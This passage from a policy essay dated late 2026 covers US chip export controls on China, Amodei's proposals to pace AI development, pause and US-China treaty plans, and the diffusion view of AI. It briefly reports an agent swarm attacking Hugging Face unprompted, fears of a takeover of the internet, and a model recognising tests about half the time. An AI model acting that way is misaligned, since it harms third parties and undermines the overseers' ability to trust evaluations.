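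The number of chips is also large. The Commerce Department had approved 879,868 by 11 May 2026, and nearly all of their computing power can be estimated from the H200's speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. By that estimate, they have more than a fifth as much computing power as Ege Erdil attributed to all the NVIDIA data centre chips in existence at the end of 2024. If that stock then tripled each year, the approved chips would have equalled about 5% of it by May 2026. Delivering them all to a country that had 10% of the world's AI compute would have raised that country's compute by half.

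The financial cost of refusing these sales was small in 2026. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year even though the company told investors to expect none from China. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October, journalist Maggie Eastland reported. When customers elsewhere will buy every chip, a ban changes who gets the chips more than how many Nvidia sells. Lost sales are a more serious objection on longer timelines because supply could catch up with demand, which would raise the cost of a ban.

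### What the United States has done since 2022

| Date | American action |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Widens the controls and covers chips sent to other countries for Chinese companies |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with licences for chips worldwide and controls on some models |
| May 2025 | Announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
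| December 2025 | Agrees to allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers |
| By 11 May 2026 | Approves 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited exports by dividing the world into tiers with different access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies and allied governments protested, and that the Trump administration did not formally repeal the rule until 19 November 2026. For 18 months, companies were unsure which parts of it still applied.

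A January 2026 rule set conditions on H200 sales to China. Applicants had to show that the sales would not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory had tested the product, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers bought, and the US government would take 25% of the sale price.

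Far more chips were approved than delivered. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the department approved about a quarter of the chips requested, across 21 applications. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had shipped by May. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that shipments had begun but that "very few" chips had shipped (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November. The policy therefore provides almost no evidence about whether selling chips slows China's own industry or speeds up its AI.

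While Washington debated chip sales to China, Chinese companies were renting computing power from data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule banned chip exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers.

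The rule of November 2026 covers this rental business. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit also applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, and to chips already installed if their use changes. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

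The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Using those chips at 40% of their capacity, a company would need more than 50 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. The limit is so far below what the largest models require that the rule will also restrict how much AI Chinese companies can run abroad, so it matters on long timelines as well as short ones.

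The rule may face a legal challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it thought it lacked that authority.

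Congress was meanwhile considering three bills that would go further.

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, restrict remote access to advanced chips and give Congress more say over exports.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, so that buyers could not secretly pass them on to China.
- **The Match Act** would have American officials negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, then impose controls on those countries' companies.

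Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed the day before to include all three bills in the annual defence bill. The final text had not yet appeared and Congress had not passed the bill, although it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Negotiators had softened the Match Act to let companies such as ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission. An earlier version would have banned the work.

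### How far timelines explain American policy

Beliefs about timelines probably influenced the Biden administration's controls. The historian Chris Miller says the 2022 rules came about because officials on the National Security Council concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Transformer reports that key officials grew more concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT. It also reports that many in Washington came to think AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. But the first controls came a month before ChatGPT, and a government can worry about chips being used in weapons without expecting AGI.

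Some Trump officials explicitly rejected short timelines. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology, which is close to Carnegie's diffusion strategy.

There were other reasons for the H200 decision. In a December letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a report that White House officials had found a Huawei system to perform as well as one built from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and had considered how many chips Huawei could make. If Huawei's products were that good, a ban would achieve less on any timeline. The government's 25% share of the price also gave it a financial reason to allow sales.

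Lobbying also influenced chip policy. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, with White House support, against the Gain AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones. Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call (2026). A majority that large probably includes members who do not expect superintelligence soon.

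The House Foreign Affairs Committee supported the Chip Security Act in March for openly military reasons. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes its chairman, Brian Mast, on Chinese espionage and theft and on the use of AI chips on today's battlefields. Keeping better targeting software from China's army in 2027 could justify controls even if transformative AI were 30 years away.

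Evidence of diversion explains the tightening in November 2026 better than any change in forecasts. Investigators were examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and large Nvidia customer, had helped supply China with restricted chips. BIS (2026) said its remote-access rule was meant to prevent such workarounds. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that Republican and Democratic sponsors of the three bills cited Nvidia's dealings when they asked for votes, and that the Democrats had just won control of both houses of Congress.

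Changes in expected timelines also don't explain the dates of the policy changes well. The administration approved hundreds of thousands of chips in the first months of 2026, while the AI Futures Project was moving its forecasts to earlier dates. METR published its findings about Anthropic on 5 November, less than two weeks before the remote-access rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council had already been pressing a reluctant Commerce Department over Chinese access to chips. Forecasts seem to have influenced officials' arguments, while commercial pressure and evidence of evasion had more effect on when the rules changed.

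Timelines could matter more for the details of the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland reports that it would block Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an earlier draft with a permanent ban. If an 18-month ban began in January 2027 and then lapsed, China could buy the chips from July 2028 and train new models on them between mid-2029 and early 2031. That delay would be long enough for someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but several years too short for someone who shares Alexander's median date of 2034.

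## How expected timelines change AI strategy

Export controls slow down one country. Many people with short timelines also want to slow down the leading AI companies, including American ones, because they doubt that researchers will learn to control superhuman AI before someone builds it. People who hold the diffusion view expect to have more time. They would rather help society use AI well and withstand its misuse than limit who can build it.

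### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had started to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Researchers can now study these faults directly, so he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

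He proposed three steps.

1. AI companies give outside evaluators continuing access to their systems and staff, as banks do with supervisors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Governments might have to exempt such talks from antitrust law, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, particularly China, and find ways to detect cheating.

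Anthropic took the first step on its own and promised six METR staff "employee-like" access. But Mother Jones reports that evaluators still depend on each company's permission. One co-author of METR's report on Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw.

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. Regulators could block a model whose safety measures had not kept up with its abilities, although Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gave no specific thresholds. Companies would also have to wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic itself will wait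 14 days, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these waits would gain. The table gives the medians, which are very uncertain (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
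|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3½–5 months |

The longer wait gains this much time only if it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay gains only two or three days because the company's other research continues.

### Pausing and making a deal

The AI Futures Project supports waiting periods but thinks they are far from enough. Lifland expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so American companies can't gain enough time by themselves. His group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The two governments would then negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research as slowly as they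 could without losing.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) is a scenario describing the group's preferred deal, Plan A, which they call a recommendation rather than a prediction. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* outlines the plan's stages.

| Period | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China stop developing new models but keep using existing ones |
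| 2030–2035 | AI improves gradually, up to the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2039 | AI stays at that level while researchers finish the work on alignment |
| From 2040 | Governments relax the limits, and superintelligence follows |

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial guide, describes a deal between America and China in a scenario where superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Every leading company would publish its algorithms, so that other countries could see and object to dangerous research. Each side would build its new data centres where the other could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each government would destroy its own chips rather than let its rival take them. Companies would keep their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secret, because a hidden project could use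 stolen or published weights to start its own intelligence explosion, and because anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards.

Others would postpone superintelligence until someone can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes this, and admits that it would give up America's technological lead and impose costs on industry. The AI Futures Project calls this approach Plan S. It prefers Plan A, mainly because it expects any treaty to fail eventually, as the START nuclear arms treaties did after thirty years. It would rather build superintelligence carefully while the deal holds. Plan S is the better choice for someone who thinks the deal would last, or that the danger from more capable AI would outweigh its help with safety research.

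Plan A is slow only by its authors' standards. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy under the plan roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Someone who expects hospitals to take 15 years to reorganise would not believe those figures, but the argument for a verified deal does not depend on them.

### Resilience and adoption

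In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor start from the harm AI might do once people use it. They recommend resilience, which makes society better able to absorb harm from any source, over nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a salesman or a fraudster, but spam filters and banks can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the email.

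*AI as Normal Technology* argues against nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, partly because it becomes harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Nonproliferation also leaves AI in the hands of a few companies or governments, which could abuse their position. And if everyone relied on the same few models, one flaw could do damage everywhere. The AI Futures Project also fears concentrated power, and in its *AI 2040*, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a central authority should limit how capable anyone's AI can become.

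Proponents of the diffusion view also want governments to help people use AI, for instance by training workers, digitising public records and resolving legal uncertainty. "AI as Normal Technology" cites a 2000 US law that made electronic signatures valid, which helped online commerce spread.

A pause in frontier development need not stop AI from spreading through the economy. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that people could keep using today's chatbots and firms could keep finding new uses for them. Semafor's *View* makes a similar point, that current models could support years of growth. Narayanan thinks existing models are capable enough to transform the economy, so on his view a pause should do relatively little harm. He would still have reasons to oppose it, because agents might become reliable more slowly and whoever enforced the pause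 would gain the kind of control he distrusts.

### What it means to win

Governments face a similar choice between reaching a capability first and spreading it through the economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries overtake their rivals by using a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, across many industries, even if another country leads in inventing it.

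Ding compares Germany, which led the world in chemistry around 1900, with the United States, where firms spread machine tools and standardised parts through far more of the economy. He attributes this wider spread to schools that trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, which he argues mattered more than a small scientific elite. Japan led in parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s without overtaking the United States, where computers spread more widely. A government that accepts this argument would put more effort into technical colleges and common standards, and less into being first by a few months.

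Ding's argument rests on a few historical cases, and none of those technologies could do research or train its own users. If AI can do both, the first country to have it might also spread it fastest. His argument is therefore strongest if the diffusion view's assumptions hold.

American officials have described AI as a race while also emphasising adoption. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, but it also identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as a bottleneck. David Sacks has defined winning as the world running on American technology, which is a matter of market share abroad.

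China's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 focuses more consistently on diffusion. It aims for usage rates of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. These targets measure how many people or firms have the technology, so China could meet them with little change in output, just as most firms in Western surveys use AI but few notice a gain.

### Why the same timeline can lead to opposite strategies

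Amodei and the AI Futures Project both expect very powerful AI soon, but Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build such AI first, and he thinks good choices can make the risks very small. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman would respond to the possibility of superintelligence with tighter chip controls. The mathematician Olle Häggström wants a full stop. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing from 90 km/h to 85 would not help.

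Two officials who both expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could still want different strategies, and better timeline forecasts would not resolve their disagreement. One might want to win the race because she thinks companies can control the AI and China would cheat on any treaty. The other might want a treaty because he thinks nobody can control it and China's leaders have the same reason to be afraid.

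People with different forecasts can also agree on parts of a strategy. In November 2026, Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo appeared together on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil thought it was too early to pause. They nevertheless agreed that the world needs a workable plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

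Commercial pressure also affects strategy. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company's leaders can expect disaster and still keep developing AI, because stopping alone would lose them customers and researchers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi criticises Anthropic for encouraging others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself.

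### Would slowing down only delay the problem?

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks slowing AI progress would achieve little. In November 2026 he argued in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that if an intelligence explosion is possible, AI will reach the threshold for it sooner or later. Halving the pace of progress would move the explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments could arrange one, because every advance gives its owner an advantage. He also doesn't expect alignment research to keep up once AI starts improving explosively. Even at the present rate of progress, he adds, AI would soon be superhuman in most fields, so the explosion may not be the right thing to argue about.

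Smith's dates follow from his assumptions, but the value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Suppose safety researchers achieve one unit of progress in 2027 and double their yearly progress after that. They would have achieved three units by the end of 2028 and 15 by the end of 2030, so two more years would give them five times as much. The extra progress would be worthless if their methods could never work on superhuman AI, which is close to what Smith believes. Amodei's hope for "an extra year or two" is also a judgement, and Lifland doubts that so little time would be enough.

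Smith's calculation also assumes that a slowdown ends when the explosion begins, but a waiting period would have the most effect during the explosion. In the earlier illustration, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before, so 20 doublings would take 35 months. If every doubling required a new model, and research paused for two months after each one, the same 20 doublings would take 75 months, and the horizon could no longer become infinite by a fixed date. In practice, researchers would keep working with older models, so the delay would be smaller, as the AI Futures Project's estimates show.

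Paul Christiano gives another reason to slow down early in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He would slow down now to build the security and governance that would let the world slow down more sharply later. Inspectors who already know how to count chips and monitor data centres could enforce a halt much sooner than inspectors starting from nothing. This answers part of Smith's objection, since a total halt may be impossible today but possible after several years of preparation.

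### What both schools agreed on in 2025

In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology". The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk. It grew out of a two-day workshop where several participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, wrote the first draft.

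The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and cooperate at least as well as top humans. All five authors agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. They also made several forecasts that people can begin to check.

| Shared forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
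| AI may match or beat experts on nearly all current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Well on the way |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Still open, but no longer shared |
| In early 2029, AI will still be unable to discover new science independently | In doubt for mathematics |
| AI may still fail at simple everyday tasks at the end of 2029 | Consistent with the evidence so far |
| AI will remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss | Supported |

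Benchmark scores have risen quickly. The statement mentions ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, as a test that AI might soon master. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored below 1%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9% with tools OpenAI designed for managing context.

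The two schools shared a forecast about strong AGI for only a year. In the statement, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland). By November 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. The shared forecast could still prove right, but the two schools can no longer say that they expect much the same from the next few years.

The prediction about science is harder to judge. Mother Jones describes leading models as superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, and reports that an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. This does not show that AI can discover new science independently, since a proof is not an experiment and a person was involved, but it makes the forecast look less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

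The attack on Hugging Face and safety tests of GPT-6 Astra both support the forecast about misalignment. Rodriguez reports that, about half the time, the model recognised that it was being tested. When a model may know it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

The five authors also agreed on the need for independent audits, whistleblower protection, more alignment research, and governments with enough technical staff to follow the industry. They thought current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. The *AI 2027* team accepted that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. The public saw little of the best evidence in METR's investigation of Anthropic, so practice is still far from the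 openness the five asked for.

The two sides still disagreed about what would happen after the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The two sides also had not resolved whether automated research could bypass the slow process of learning from real use, or whether controls would work without alignment. They therefore did not agree on a pause, although both wanted much of the monitoring that a pause would require.

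### Planning for more than one date

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, Toby Ord argues that planners should prepare for both early and late transformative AI rather than choose a side. He recommends hedging against early arrival, because the world would be least prepared for it, while also starting work whose benefits come late. He applied this to a forecast Kokotajlo held at the time, which gave a 28% chance of top-expert-level AI during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later still. Under that forecast, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period.

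Ord expects certainty about when transformative AI will arrive to come too late for anything but hasty action, so he doesn't see waiting for it as a solution. But he thinks specialists in AI safety may neglect slow projects such as founding research fields, writing books and training doctoral students. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. If the chance of transformative AI before then is one in five, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. For someone who puts that chance at 60%, the book keeps only 40%, though it might still be worth writing if it was much better than the alternatives.

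Mowshowitz applies a similar test after the November forecasts. He calls a plan bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 timeline allows, and equally bad if it has no fallback for a later date.

A government might compare two measures. The first is a permanent team that tests new models and helps hospitals and power companies repair the weaknesses it finds. The second is a one-year halt to training more capable models. The table gives invented scores for the net benefit of each.

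| Measure | Superhuman AI would arrive before 2029 | It would arrive later |
|---|---|---|
| Testing team | +20 | +12 |
| One-year halt | +60 | −15 |

If p is the chance of the early date, the team's expected benefit is 20p + 12(1 − p) and the halt's is 60p − 15(1 − p).

| Chance of the early date | Testing team | One-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.8 | −7.5 |
| 20% | 13.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 16 | 22.5 |

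The team is worth having at any probability. With these scores, the halt only breaks even at Erdil's 20%. It becomes better than the team at about 40%, so it is the better choice at 50%, which is still lower than Kokotajlo's estimate.

The choice depends on the scores as much as the dates. If existing models kept spreading during the halt, so that it lost only 5 on the later date, it would be worthwhile at any chance of the early date above 8%, and many people with long timelines could support it. If Smith is right that a year's delay would achieve nothing, the 60 falls to zero and no forecast can justify the halt. The government could also begin with the team and have it prepare for a halt by working out how to verify that companies had stopped training. Little would be wasted if superhuman AI came late, and without that preparation a halt in 2028 might be impossible to enforce.
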